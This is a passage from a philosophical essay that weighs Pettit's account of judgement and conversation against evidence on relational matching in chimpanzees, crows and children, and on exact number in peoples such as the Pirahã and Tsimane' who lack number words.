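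Pettit's best defence is that the practices could have come before the thoughts. He draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks that full apprentice learning goes back a few hundred thousand years but that a simpler form existed a couple of million years ago. In the simpler form, adults left tools, half-made tools and raw materials within reach, and the young learned by trying things out, so nobody had to correct them. We can imagine a later stage at which an adult knocks a poisonous berry out of a child's hand. The adult has to want the child not to eat the berry, but doesn't have to think the child has misclassified it.

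This avoids outright circularity, but it doesn't explain how knocking away a berry becomes disagreeing about what sort of berry it is. Pettit's explanation is that teacher and learner assume they are after a common pattern, so his account depends heavily on why they would assume this.

Pettit, in *Analyzing Concepts and Allocating Referents*, argues that speakers have to assume by default that they mean the same things by their words, because otherwise they could hardly start or continue a conversation. They can drop the assumption if they turn out to have too little in common. On this view, two hunters who were used to talking things over would not have parted at dusk, even if neither had ever taught the other anything. This makes it more believable that they would treat a disagreement as a mistake, but the reason now depends on conversation, and so on public signs.

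### A hunter with nobody to disagree with

In a note, Pettit considers whether an individual humanoid might learn to correct itself without comparing its responses with anyone else's. It might notice over the years that its responses vary, work out what interferes with them, and try to track the property that shows up when nothing interferes. Simon Blackburn defended private rule-following of this sort in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984). Pettit concedes that such self-correction is conceivable but thinks it "hardly robustly likely".

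A hunter who lived alone could presumably do the same. He might see an animal that looks striped at dusk and take it for a tigroo, then find at dawn that it is a deer standing among reeds. After a few such evenings he stops trusting his eyes at dusk. He has compared two responses to one animal and decided that one was mistaken, as two hunters might, except that both responses were his own.

A community's advantage over the lone hunter is one of degree. He may seem to have no independent check, because he also decides that dawn is a better time to look. If his way of sorting animals gradually shifted, he might not be able to tell a correction from a change in what he meant. A community would have the same problem if all its members shifted together, and Pettit accepts that a whole generation can miss a property. Company makes errors easier to find and this kind of drift less likely. The hunter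 also gets some correction from the animals, since a tigroo he has mistaken for a deer may attack him.

Pettit makes this concession only for a humanoid that already hunts with others and may share words with them. But the lone hunter's reasoning doesn't seem to depend on companions or shared signs. If he could reason this way at all, neither is necessary for treating one's own responses as fallible. Pettit can still maintain that having companions makes it far more likely.

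### Conflicting evidence, with and without company

The likelihood of the solitary route depends partly on facts about animals. In the marble experiment that O'Madagain and his colleagues published in 2022, three-year-olds were more likely to look again when a partner chose differently than when their own evidence conflicted, while the opposite was true of great apes.

O'Madagain thinks the children's results support the book, but that the apes' results undermine its suggestion, made in several places, that only creatures that converse have judgement. He points out that a solitary predator has its own reason to double-check. If it has contradictory information about where its prey is, it will catch more by looking again than by wavering.

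The apes' behaviour also counts against Pettit's claim to Carroll that animals' beliefs simply update as their surroundings change, and that animals make no intentional effort to form a belief. An ape that goes to look again before it chooses seems to be making such an effort. Pettit could reply that looking again is an automatic response to conflict, but then someone could say the same about the three-year-olds.

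The children's results support the book less directly than they may appear to. The children looked again because they saw their partner make a different choice, which isn't a conversation. Since three-year-olds can already talk, the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without language. The results fit the 2023 paper better, because on its account a difference in how two creatures respond can be enough to raise a doubt.

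Schleihauf and colleagues published a further study in *Science* in 2025, "Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs". According to O'Madagain, it provides evidence that apes abandon a belief when they discover that their evidence for it was faulty. This differs from ordinary updating. Suppose a chimpanzee hears a rattle in a box and concludes that there is food inside. Seeing that the box is empty would give it new evidence about the food, whereas finding out that a stone made the noise would show it that the rattle was a poor guide. To give up the belief for the second reason, it must have kept some track of what the belief was based on.

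Pettit's humanoids do something similar when they realise that distance or bad light misled them, and the chimpanzee in this example doesn't need anyone to disagree with. So a creature may be more likely than Pettit supposes to start correcting itself without help from others. The lone hunter goes one step further, though, by directing this caution at his own sorting of animals.

### Turning the story into psychology

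The journal *Mind and Language* held a symposium on the book in 2026. In his commentary, the psychologist Hannes Rakoczy calls the book a rich source of inspiration for research on children and other animals, but wonders how its "armchair genealogy" could be "psychologized". In his *Reply to commentators on When minds converse* (2026), Pettit briefly summarises the book and considers some of the points in each response. He told Carroll that he would much rather see the account overturned than ignored.

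Rakoczy's question is difficult because a story about humanoids makes no predictions about anyone else. If apes monitor their evidence without conversation, Pettit can still say that humanoids would have come to do so through conversation. To test the account, someone would have to turn it into a claim about human development. One such claim is that children first treat another person's disagreement as a reason to look again, and only later treat their own conflicting evidence that way. The behaviour of the three-year-olds fits this claim.

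A bolder claim is that conversation, and not just company, makes the difference. If so, deaf children whose families don't sign should begin to doubt their own conclusions later than other children who have just as much company. If both groups began at the same age, it would be hard to maintain that conversation was responsible.

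## Chimpanzees given tokens for "same" and "different"

Psychologists have tested what chimpanzees can think without signs by giving signs to some animals and not to others, then setting both groups the same problem. Nobody would withhold signs from a child to run a similar test.

In *relational matching*, an animal sees a sample pair of objects and has to choose another pair that is alike or unlike in the same way. If the sample is two shoes, the right choice is two apples rather than an eraser and a padlock. If the sample is the eraser and padlock, the animal should choose another unlike pair, such as a cup and a paperweight.

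The right choice resembles the sample only in how its two items are related to each other. An animal can't find it by looking for shared features, because neither the apples nor the eraser and padlock have any in common with the two shoes. It can't rely on a learned preference for apples either, because the apples are right after one sample and wrong after another.

### Sarah and four other chimpanzees

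David Premack taught chimpanzees to use pieces of plastic as words. *Sameness Versus Difference*, an overview of this research, describes how a chimpanzee learned to put the plastic word "same" between two oranges and "different" between a banana and an apple. Most of the animals could then do this with new pairs. They could also match relations, and got their first problem right with essentially no further training. Sarah, the best known of them, also completed analogies such as "can opener is to can as key is to padlock".

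Chimpanzees without tokens for "same" and "different" did much worse. *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, 2001) describes four infant chimpanzees that learned to match a lock with a lock and a cup with a cup. They immediately matched other objects in the same way, but they didn't learn to match pairs by relation even after extensive training.

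The infant chimpanzees were sensitive to sameness, though they couldn't use it to make a choice. In another test, each infant played with a pair of objects fixed to a board and then received a new pair. It spent less time on the new pair if the objects matched in both pairs, or differed in both, as if the relation were familiar.

Sarah had learned to read and produce strings of plastic words, so her success might have depended on something like grammar. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested her alongside three chimpanzees with simpler training, who had learned to choose a heart-shaped token for a matching pair and a diagonal bar for a non-matching one, and had also worked with number tokens. During the test the tokens were out of sight, and the animals got a reward whichever pair they chose, so the rewards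 couldn't teach them the answers. The three scored 91, 81 and 84 per cent and Sarah scored 81.2 per cent, where chance was 50. They did well from the first set of objects onwards.

A fifth chimpanzee, with neither kind of training, scored 53 per cent. Thompson and colleagues concluded that experience with tokens, not language itself, made the difference. But one untrained animal is a weak comparison, and this one also matched single objects correctly only 70 per cent of the time. The infants' failure supports the conclusion, although they were much younger.

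### How a token could help

Thompson and his colleagues suggested that the tokens turned a hard problem into an easy one:

1. The sample AA makes the chimpanzee think of the heart.
2. BB also makes it think of the heart, while CD makes it think of the bar.
3. The chimpanzee matches heart with heart, and so chooses BB.

The last step is only the matching of like with like, which the infants could do after training with a lock and a cup.

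The philosopher Andy Clark made this explanation well known. In *Material Symbols* (2006), he argues that labelling gives a learner new objects to perceive, to which it can apply its existing abilities. On Fodor's view, the brain understands a word by translating it into an inner code, after which the word itself is no longer needed. Clark thinks that words continue to help with the thinking, much as a spade helps someone dig a garden. The chimpanzees are his favourite example, because a mental image of a plastic heart seems to help them without containing any analysis of sameness.

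The evidence for these steps is indirect, since nobody has observed a chimpanzee recalling a token. Hutchins (2008) argues that the chimpanzees only appear to think with symbols, and that their behaviour depends on non-symbolic representations.

According to Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, tokens also did not help rhesus macaques match relations, even though the macaques learned to choose a circle after a like pair and a triangle after an unlike one, and did so correctly with new pairs. Macaques also seem not to notice relations in the way that infant chimpanzees do. In one test, they spent 52 per cent of their looking time on a pair with a new relation and 48 per cent on a pair with a familiar one, which is no better than chance. With single objects, they spent 60 per cent of their looking time on the new one.

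Thompson, Rattermann and Oden infer that a token can become a symbol for a relation only if the animal already perceives that relation. This can't be the full explanation, because the macaques chose the right token for new pairs, so they must have responded to something that like pairs have in common. The three steps above require no more than that. Perhaps the macaques didn't think of the tokens when the tokens were absent, or thought of them but never compared them.

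There is also a simpler explanation of the chimpanzees' success. Token training repeatedly rewards an animal for attending to whether two things are alike, so it may later attend to this in matching problems too, without thinking of a token. An experimenter could compare the explanations by teaching some chimpanzees to use tokens, and others to reach left for like pairs and right for unlike ones. If the second group then matched relations just as well, success would not depend on the token being an object that the animal can see and remember.

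### Whether the relation becomes an object of thought

If the chimpanzees do recall the tokens, they might be thinking about sameness, or only about hearts and bars. A library assistant can shelve geology books together by matching the codes on their spines, even if he can't read the books' language and never thinks about geology. The chimpanzee also has to assign the codes, but that takes only sensitisation to sameness, and to compare them it need only compare two images. If it is thinking only about the tokens, it succeeds because they are easier to think about than the relations they replace.

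Clark similarly says in *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* that putting a thought into words creates an object, which we can then attend to without having had any earlier thoughts about thoughts. Replacing something with an object in this way could be the first step towards thinking about it. A chimpanzee might begin by comparing hearts and go on to use the heart to learn more about sameness, for instance that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. The matching experiments didn't test for anything like that.

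Sarah's analogies are better evidence. A can opener is different from a can, a key from a padlock, and a key from a banana. The token for "different" fits all three pairs, so Sarah must have used something more specific than the two tokens to work out which pairs go together. *Sameness Versus Difference* suggests that she recognised the goal of opening.

The hearts and bars also may not have been signs at all. Someone who understands a sign can go from the thing to the sign and back. Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, describe an experiment by Sidman and others in which monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children learned to choose a particular colour when they saw lines at a particular angle. Only the children could then choose the angle when they saw the colour. Dymond and Stewart add that even chimpanzees with some language-like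 training failed similar tests. A chimpanzee that can go from a like pair to a heart, but not from a heart to a like pair, is closer to giving a trained response, like the pigeon's "troor", than to using a sign.

If the heart was a sign, it need not have been a public one, since no one used it to communicate during the test. At most, the chimpanzee used it to remind itself of something, as it would a private mark. So even if the tokens were essential, the experiment wouldn't show that a creature needs to *share* signs with others.

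In *The codes of man and beasts* (1983), Premack distinguished an "imaginal" code, which represents how things look and where they are, from an abstract code for judging relations between relations. He argued that language training can't create the abstract code but may help a species that already has it to use it. In a reply, *Intellectual Codes* (1983), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised the more basic question of whether relations were the real source of difficulty. Perhaps chimpanzees find it just as hard to make judgements about properties. Testing this would require a problem that called for a judgement about a property itself, and Bennett admitted that he couldn't think of one that would work with chimpanzees. Without such a problem, we can't tell whether a token for "triangular" would help an animal think about triangularity.

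### Sweets and numerals

A sign can also help an animal act against an impulse. Clark describes an experiment that Sarah Boysen and her colleagues published in 1996. An adult chimpanzee called Sheba, who had learned numerals, sat with another chimpanzee in front of two plates of sweets. Whichever plate Sheba pointed to went to the other chimpanzee, so she had to point to the smaller heap to get the larger one. She kept pointing to the larger heap. She visibly hated the result, but she couldn't improve unless the experimenters greatly increased the difference in reward.

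The experimenters then put the sweets in covered containers with numerals on the lids. Sheba now pointed to the smaller number and got more sweets.

Boysen and her colleagues think that the sight of food triggers a quick reaching response, which takes over before the animal can apply the rule it has learned. A larger heap triggers it more strongly. Sheba can tell from the numerals that a lid marked 4 covers more sweets than a lid marked 2, but the numeral 4 isn't bigger or more appetising than the numeral 2, so it doesn't trigger the response. In Clark's terms, the symbol loosens the bond between perception and action.

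This helps explain why a creature might need signs to use something it already knows. Sheba could evidently tell the larger heap from the smaller, since she kept choosing it. When numerals replaced the sweets, she could use the difference to choose the smaller quantity instead. This is some evidence that a quantity could guide her behaviour without an instance in view, but she may have been thinking only about those two particular heaps of sweets.

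Relational matching is different because the chimpanzee has no tempting response to suppress. Seeing a pair of shoes doesn't tempt it to reach for the eraser and padlock. If tokens help with this task, they probably do so by making likeness easier to attend to or compare.

### Crows, parrots and monkeys without tokens

For some years, only humans and symbol-trained chimpanzees seemed able to match relations. Christie and Gentner (2014) note that chimpanzees have passed such tests in as few as 32 trials, but only after symbolic training. Results from other species have since made it hard to argue that tokens are necessary.

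Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first taught two hooded crows to match cards by colour, shape and number of items. The crows then saw cards with pairs of items for the first time. In 36 of the 48 trials in each session, one choice repeated the sample's size, shape or colour, and the crow got mealworms only for choosing it. In the other 12, the only correct match was the card whose two items were related in the same way as the sample's, but the crow got mealworms whichever card it chose.

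There were eight sessions each for size, shape and colour, which makes 96 relational trials of each kind for each bird:

| Relation between the two items | First crow | Second crow |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different size | 72.9% | 76.0% |
| Same or different shape | 74.0% | 77.1% |
| Same or different colour | 61.5% | 71.9% |

The crows didn't improve over the eight sessions. In the first session of each kind, they averaged 77.8 per cent on the relational trials, slightly better than on the others, so they seem to have had the ability before the test. Smirnova and colleagues think that the crows' earlier training gave them a broad concept of sameness, and that extensive experience with sameness is enough, even without a symbol for it. The researchers do not claim that crows process relations as people do.

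Dymond and Stewart point out several weaknesses in the method, including that a crow might have switched quickly from one cup to the other and that no second observer checked the scoring. They also suggest that the crows may have heard or smelt the live mealworms. That could have helped the birds in training, but it can't explain their choices in the relational trials, because both cups held worms.

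Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues report in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that amazon parrots, like the crows, matched relations without being trained to do so. Dymond and Stewart mention a 2016 experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik on imprinting, the process by which newly hatched birds learn what to follow. They consider it arguably much better controlled than the crow study, and think it suggests that young birds can match relations too, though in a far simpler task.

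Other animals have learned relational matching through long practice. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the task to 29 baboons and concluded that animals can perceive analogies without language, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*. The baboons that learned it needed very many trials. Some chimpanzees without tokens have learned it too. *Sameness Versus Difference* puts the number of trials they needed in the hundreds, while Thompson, Rattermann and Oden put it in the thousands and warn that the published reports give few details.

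An animal that succeeds after thousands of rewarded trials may have found some other regularity in the pictures, whereas the token-trained chimpanzees and the crows succeeded at once and without useful feedback. The crows are therefore the stronger evidence that animals don't need tokens, even though there were only two of them.

### Sameness or variety

All of these animals might have passed without comparing relations. A card with two blue crosses looks uniform and a card with a blue cross and a yellow one looks mixed, so an animal could match cards by whether they look uniform or mixed. In a critique of the crow study that Dymond and Stewart summarise, Jennifer Vonk suggested that the birds needed to notice only whether a card had one colour or two.

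A standard measure of variety is *entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the items in a display that are of kind *i*. In AA, all the items are of one kind, so *H* = 0. In CD, each of two kinds makes up half the display, so *H* = 1. An animal that registered this quantity could match 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, and would never make a mistake.

With pairs, the two explanations always predict the same choice, but with larger displays they can predict different ones. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 for AAAA, about 0.81 for AAAB and 2 for ABCD. An animal that judges whether all the items are the same should group AAAB with ABCD, since neither is uniform, while an animal that responds to variety should find AAAB closer to AAAA. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, studied how the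 number of items in a display affected learning in five capuchins, and reported the first evidence of same–different relational matching in a New World monkey.

Bennett anticipated the general point in 1983. He imagined a chimpanzee that has to match a white disc with red dots to a yellow disc with purple dots, and not to a plain blue or green one. The chimpanzee may simply see the dotted discs as spotted, although we could describe its choice as a judgement about relations, because some parts of a dotted disc differ from others while all the parts of a plain disc are alike. Whether an animal perceives a relation or a simple feature depends on what it finds similar, which we have to discover by experiment.

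Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli took the objection furthest in "Darwin's Mistake" (2008). They argue that animals can pass relational matching tests by responding to the variety in each display, which requires no grasp of relations. On their view, only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of relations that don't depend on how particular things look, and reason about the roles things play in those relations. Flemming uses similar terms in his dissertation, *An Analogical Paradox for Nonhuman Primates*, where he describes the evidence for analogy by "representation reinterpretation" in monkeys as sparse and debated.

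The objection is strong against the crows and the baboons. Even so, an animal that matches displays by variety is responding to more than their individual elements, since the matching displays have none in common. Variety is fairly abstract, but the animal responds to it as a property of each display rather than as a relation that it compares with another.

Variety doesn't explain everything about the chimpanzees, however. When the infants handled pairs of objects, they noticed whether the two were alike, so they could have matched pairs by variety, but they didn't, even after extensive training. Penn and his colleagues could reply that noticing variety and choosing by it are different abilities, and that token training provides the second. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain Sarah's success with the can opener and key. The objects in each of those pairs were unlike, and those in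 a wrong answer might be too, so variety couldn't have guided her.

### Children with and without the word

According to *Sameness Versus Difference*, children begin to match relations at four or five. They notice relations long before that. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden report that seven-month-old babies who had seen a pair of identical objects then looked longer at a new pair whose objects differed, and those who had seen a pair of different objects looked longer at a new pair of identical objects.

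Rattermann and Gentner tested whether words help with a slightly different task. A child and an experimenter each had three objects arranged by size. The experimenter put a sticker under one of hers, and the child had to look under their own object of the same *relative* size. The objects were chosen to mislead, so the child's largest might look just like the experimenter's middle one. Three-year-olds chose correctly 54 per cent of the time with plain pots and boxes, but only 32 per cent of the time with colourful, detailed objects such as a toy house and a pot of silk flowers, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

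Other three-year-olds first practised with families of toy penguins and bears, in which the largest was called "Daddy", the middle one "Mommy" and the smallest "Baby". The experimenter explained that if her sticker was under her Daddy, theirs would be under their Daddy. When tested on the original objects, these children made the relational choice 89 per cent of the time with plain objects and 79 per cent with detailed ones, about as well as five-year-olds.

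In a further study, the experimenter stopped using the labels and gave the children new objects to arrange for themselves. With plain objects, 81 per cent of the children who had learned the labels reached the required standard, against 50 per cent of those who hadn't. With detailed objects, the figures were 50 and 12 per cent. So the benefit lasted without the experimenter's labels, though a child could still have been saying "Daddy" silently.

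Three-year-olds know a lot about families, and these labels prompted them to use that knowledge, so a made-up word for "largest of three" might have helped less. A child who matches Daddy with Daddy may also have replaced the relation with an easier object, as the chimpanzees may have done with the heart.

A study of tokens by Rattermann, Thompson and Lehmann had a different result. They gave children aged 18 to 24 months a relational matching test with like and unlike pairs. Over the next three days, one group learned to choose the right token for each kind of pair, while the other played with the same tokens and examples but received no instruction or feedback. Both groups then did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. The study was still under way when Thompson, Rattermann and Oden described it, and success at this age is surprisingly early. If the result holds,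 repeated exposure to like and unlike pairs helped the children, and teaching them what the tokens stood for had no measurable further effect.

### Whether the tokens were needed

Tokens seem to help chimpanzees a lot in relational matching tests. The chimpanzees that had them succeeded at once, while those without them needed long training or never learned. But tokens aren't necessary for passing, unless something is wrong with the results from both crows and parrots, and they aren't sufficient, since macaques learned to use them and still failed.

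Token training is most likely one of several kinds of experience that teach an animal to treat likeness as what matters. The crows learned this by matching many sorts of cards, and the toddlers may have learned it by playing with pairs. Tokens are probably an efficient way to teach it, because the animal has to make the same distinction repeatedly while everything else about the objects changes. Chimpanzees might also recall the tokens and compare them, but no result so far requires this explanation.

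A stricter defender of signs could accept all of this and deny that any animal in these experiments was thinking about sameness. The crows may have matched by variety, and the chimpanzees by variety or by remembering the heart tokens. That defence is hard to refute, but if success at relational matching isn't evidence of thought about a relation, then the success of the token-trained chimpanzees can't be evidence that signs make such thought possible.

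## Counting without number words

Crows can match things that are alike without having a sign for likeness, but exact number may be harder to grasp without signs. In *Of Speech*, Hobbes describes a "natural fool" who could never learn the number words in order. The man can attend to every stroke of a clock and nod at each, or say "one, one, one", but he "can never know what hour it strikes". Hobbes thinks numbering shows more clearly than anything else how we use words to record our thoughts, and he concludes that nobody can reckon with numbers without words.

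Number is a property of collections, as shape is a property of doors. Seven strokes, seven spoons and seven days all have something in common, and Hobbes's man seems unable to respond to it, let alone think about it. But he has some sensitivity to quantity. He could presumably tell noon from two o'clock, because twelve strokes are many more than two, though he would have trouble telling noon from eleven.

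### Approximate quantity and exact number

People and many other animals can judge roughly how many things there are without counting. Someone who glances at two trees can see that the one with 40 birds has more than the one with 20, but 40 and 41 look the same. A shepherd who had 41 sheep yesterday and has 40 today will look for the missing one, although the flock looks no smaller. He has the idea of an exact number, which changes whenever one thing joins the collection or leaves it.

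Researchers distinguish estimating from counting by the errors people make. They use the *coefficient of variation*, which is the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) divided by the size of the set. When people estimate, this ratio stays about the same for sets of different sizes. If it is 0.15, the spread is 0.6 for a set of four and 1.5 for a set of ten. If the answers follow a bell curve centred on the true number and people give the nearest whole number, they will be right about 60 per cent of the time with four things and 26 per cent with ten.

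People (even babies) and many animals can keep track of each item separately in sets of up to about three without counting, so we have to look at larger sets to learn what number words add.

Two collections have exactly the same number of members if and only if their members pair off with none left over. A waiter can check that there are as many forks as knives by laying one fork beside each knife, without knowing how many there are of either.

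### The Pirahã

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Peter Gordon, in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), tested six men and one woman from two villages, though most of his results come from four of the men. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked participants to make a matching row. They got about 75 per cent right, even with the longest rows. In harder tasks, such as matching a row they had seen for only a second, they did much worse as the numbers grew. Gordon also hid sweets in a box with fish drawn on the lid, then asked participants to choose between it and a box with one fish more or fewer. Even when the choice was between three fish and four, they rarely did better than chance.

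Their answers in the matching tasks were right on average, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.15, which is also typical of college students when they estimate. Gordon inferred that they understood the tasks and were trying to get them right, but could only estimate. He called this a rare and perhaps unique case in which a language prevents its speakers from having a concept.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated several of his tasks with 14 adults from another village. They used spools of thread and uninflated balloons, which don't roll about as batteries do, and first demonstrated most of the tasks with two and three spools. When they put out spools one at a time, speakers used the word *hói* only for a single spool, but when they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used it for as many as six. The word seems to mean something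 like "few" rather than "one", and Frank and colleagues concluded that Pirahã has no exact number words.

Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later gave three of the tasks to 14 other Pirahã adults. Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, compares the results:

| Task | Right answers, Frank and colleagues | Right answers, Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| Match a visible row alongside it | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
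| Match a visible row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 | – |
| Match a visible row that points away from the participant | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Match a hidden row | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Match spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 | – |

### Why a hidden row is harder

To match a visible row, a participant can put one balloon beside each spool and stop when every spool has one. This gives the right number of balloons for a row of any length, and the participant never has to represent how many spools there are.

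When the row of spools is hidden, the participant can't put balloons beside it and has to remember something about the spools. An English speaker counts them, remembers "seven" and counts out balloons until reaching that word again. Someone who can't count has only an image of the row or a rough impression of its length. A row that points away from the participant stays in view but is about as hard, because the balloons can't go next to the spools. The participant could use a finger to keep their place in the row, but Frank and colleagues think the Pirahã had no practice in such methods.

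Frank's participants did well when the row of spools was visible and badly when it was hidden. This fits the modest view that number words help people *remember* exact quantities and carry them from one place to another. On the stronger view, that number words *create* the idea of exact quantity, people without them should be content with roughly the right number of balloons even when they can see the spools. Frank and colleagues therefore call number words a "cognitive technology", comparable to an alphabet.

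They are careful about how much this shows. Their participants evidently understood that one balloon too many or too few would spoil the match, so they had some grasp of exact equality. But the experiments provide no evidence that the participants could represent the number of a large set. In the strong sense, someone has the concept of seven only if they can think about seven itself, for instance that it is one more than six. Nobody needs to do that to pair balloons with spools. So people may not need number words to understand that two collections match exactly, but may still need them to think about seven.

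### The village where someone had taught counting

In Everett and Madora's study, the Pirahã managed only 32 of 56 matches with the visible row, which looks more like Gordon's result. Everett attributes the difference from Frank and colleagues' result to Madora's teaching. Frank and colleagues didn't know that she had lived in the village they visited and had tried to teach people there to count, using number words she introduced into the language.

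The MIT laboratory run by Gibson, one of Frank's co-authors, replies on its web page, *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, that none of the people tested knew any counting words, and that all of them estimated when they couldn't pair things off. It adds that a failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a participant who fails may have thought a rough match was good enough. For example, when the laboratory asked four Pirahã adults to choose between two piles of sweets, such as five and six, the adults asked why they couldn't have all of them, and then took the nearer pile.

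Another of Everett's tests has the same problem. He stamped on the ground and asked ten people to stamp as many times as he had. When he stamped twice, they stamped 3.75 times on average. A lack of number words can't easily explain that, since people can normally keep track of two things without them.

Frank's result therefore seems the more informative of the two, but the reply doesn't fully answer Everett. Madora taught with matching exercises as well as number words. The villagers could have forgotten the words, or never learned them, and still have picked up the habit of pairing things off. If so, the matching practice helped them, and recognising exact equality would again not depend on having the words.

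### Adults who grew up among people who count

Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, found a similar division among the Mundurucu, whose language has no words for numbers above five. They could approximately compare and add quantities far larger than they had words for, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers larger than four or five. According to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, they seemed to estimate even on problems such as five minus two, whereas French participants calculated.

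The groups in all these comparisons differ in much more than vocabulary. The Pirahã don't use money or units of measurement, or keep track of their ages, so they may have little use for exact numbers. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, addressed this problem by studying deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicate by home signs. They can't hear the language around them and have never learned a sign language, but they live among people who count. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, a study of another ability in Nicaraguan home signers, describes them as sociable people who still use their gestures as their main means of communication.

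Home signers hold up fingers to show how many things there are. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) report that they hold up exactly the right number for one to three things, and approximately the right number for more. So living in a society that uses exact numbers and communicating about number aren't enough, even together, to give a person exact number signs. A home signer's raised fingers are a public sign, since they show someone else roughly how many things there are.

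The home signers lack a fixed list to recite. Susan Goldin-Meadow, one of the researchers, told TIME's *Study* that the words matter, but so does understanding the relationships behind them, such as eight being one more than seven. Deaf people who learn a conventional sign language as children learn a counting routine with it, and come to understand large numbers as hearing children do. Hobbes had identified the same lack, since the man in his example can't learn the order of the number words. He adds that even someone who knows all the words up to ten will lose count if he recites them out of order.

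However, some deaf Nicaraguan adults who couldn't recite a list of numbers could still judge the exact size of large sets in certain situations, according to a Columbia University account of research by Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas. So memorising a list may be the usual way to grasp exact numbers, but not the only one.

Growing up without a language may also do harm beyond depriving someone of number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children with late or interrupted access to language had trouble even with small quantities, which babies can represent before they know any words. The study suggests that missing a normal childhood experience may alter abilities that don't otherwise depend on language. If so, we can't assume that home signers differ from other people only in lacking certain words.

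### How high each person can count

Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, compared people within one culture rather than across cultures. They studied the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' language has words for numbers up to 100, but adults vary widely in how many they know. Of the 30 adults in the study, 15 could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other 15 could count to at least 40.

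The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* describes a procedure in which an experimenter laid out a row of pebbles and the participant had to lay out the same number, either in a parallel row or in a row at right angles to it. People who could count to 40 started with 10 pebbles. The others started with two fewer than the highest number they could count to. The experimenter made the row longer after a right answer and shorter after a wrong one, until the participant had failed three consecutive times at the same number or completed 20 trials.

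The high counters never made a mistake with parallel rows. The low counters were right only 70 per cent of the time when there were more than five pebbles. With rows at right angles, the high counters became less accurate after 28 pebbles, and the low counters lost track somewhere between 7 and 11.

Pitt and colleagues then estimated each person's *switch point*, the set size at which they stopped matching exactly and began to estimate. The idea is roughly this, where *n* is the true number of pebbles, *s* is the switch point and *w* is the coefficient of variation:

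- If *n* is no larger than *s*, the answer is *n*.
- If *n* is larger than *s*, the answers scatter around *n* with a spread of *w* × *n*.

The switch points fell at or below the highest number each person could count to. In an example from MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, someone who could count to 10 would start making mistakes at 8 or 9, and someone who could count to 15 would start at 13 or 14. Pitt and colleagues conclude that language enables people to have concepts of large exact numbers.

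This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons provide. People who can count higher may have had more schooling, or care more about getting numbers right. Either difference would explain better matching in general, but not why a person stops matching exactly near the end of their own count list. However, the evidence for this limit comes from the low counters. If each right answer added one pebble, someone who started at 10 and was right every time would reach only 29 in 20 trials, so the test could not have gone beyond the high counters' range.

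A sceptic could also say that the result is less surprising than it sounds. A person who can count will naturally do so when asked to match a row of pebbles, and nobody can count past the last number word they know. The study shows that people who ran out of words estimated, but perhaps they could have learned another method if someone had shown them one.

The low counters' mistakes with parallel rows are harder to explain. The task required no counting, only putting one pebble opposite another. Yet the low counters, who had some number words, failed at it far more often than Frank's Pirahã participants, who had none. Either the low counters didn't think of pairing or they didn't take enough care over it. This suggests that having some number words doesn't guarantee that a person will notice when two visible rows match exactly.

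Gibson told MIT News that the symbols need not be words, and that fingers might work. Emma Young, who reported on the study for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus, on which patterns of counters stand for very large numbers. Hobbes thought people had used their fingers to keep account of things before they had number words. He doesn't notice that this fits badly with his claim that there is no reckoning without words.

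Hobbes's man at the clock could do something similar on his own. Suppose he puts a pebble in a bowl at each stroke. The next time the clock strikes, he can take one out at each stroke to check whether the number is the same. If he kept twelve bowls, each filled at a different hour, he could tell which hour it was. He would never have to say a number or communicate with anyone, so the pebbles would be private marks. They would let him recognise seven strokes exactly. To think about seven itself, he would also have to work out how the bowls are related, for example that each has one more pebble than the one before.

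### Children who match without the words

Brian Butterworth and his colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2008, from tests of children in Australia's Northern Territory who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for large exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that these children did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on tasks where language could help but wasn't strictly necessary. The Melbourne children mostly relied on language and rarely used the spatial strategies that the Northern Territory children used.

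A child who remembers where each counter lay on a mat can put down the right number by putting a counter in each of those places, even when the original counters are hidden. The children clearly didn't need words to reproduce an exact quantity. Whether they had the concept of that number is less clear, for the same reason as with the Pirahã and the visible row. Butterworth's group also used a task that involved matching a series of sounds, where a spatial strategy would help much less. Anyone who thinks number concepts depend on number words most needs to explain the results of that task.

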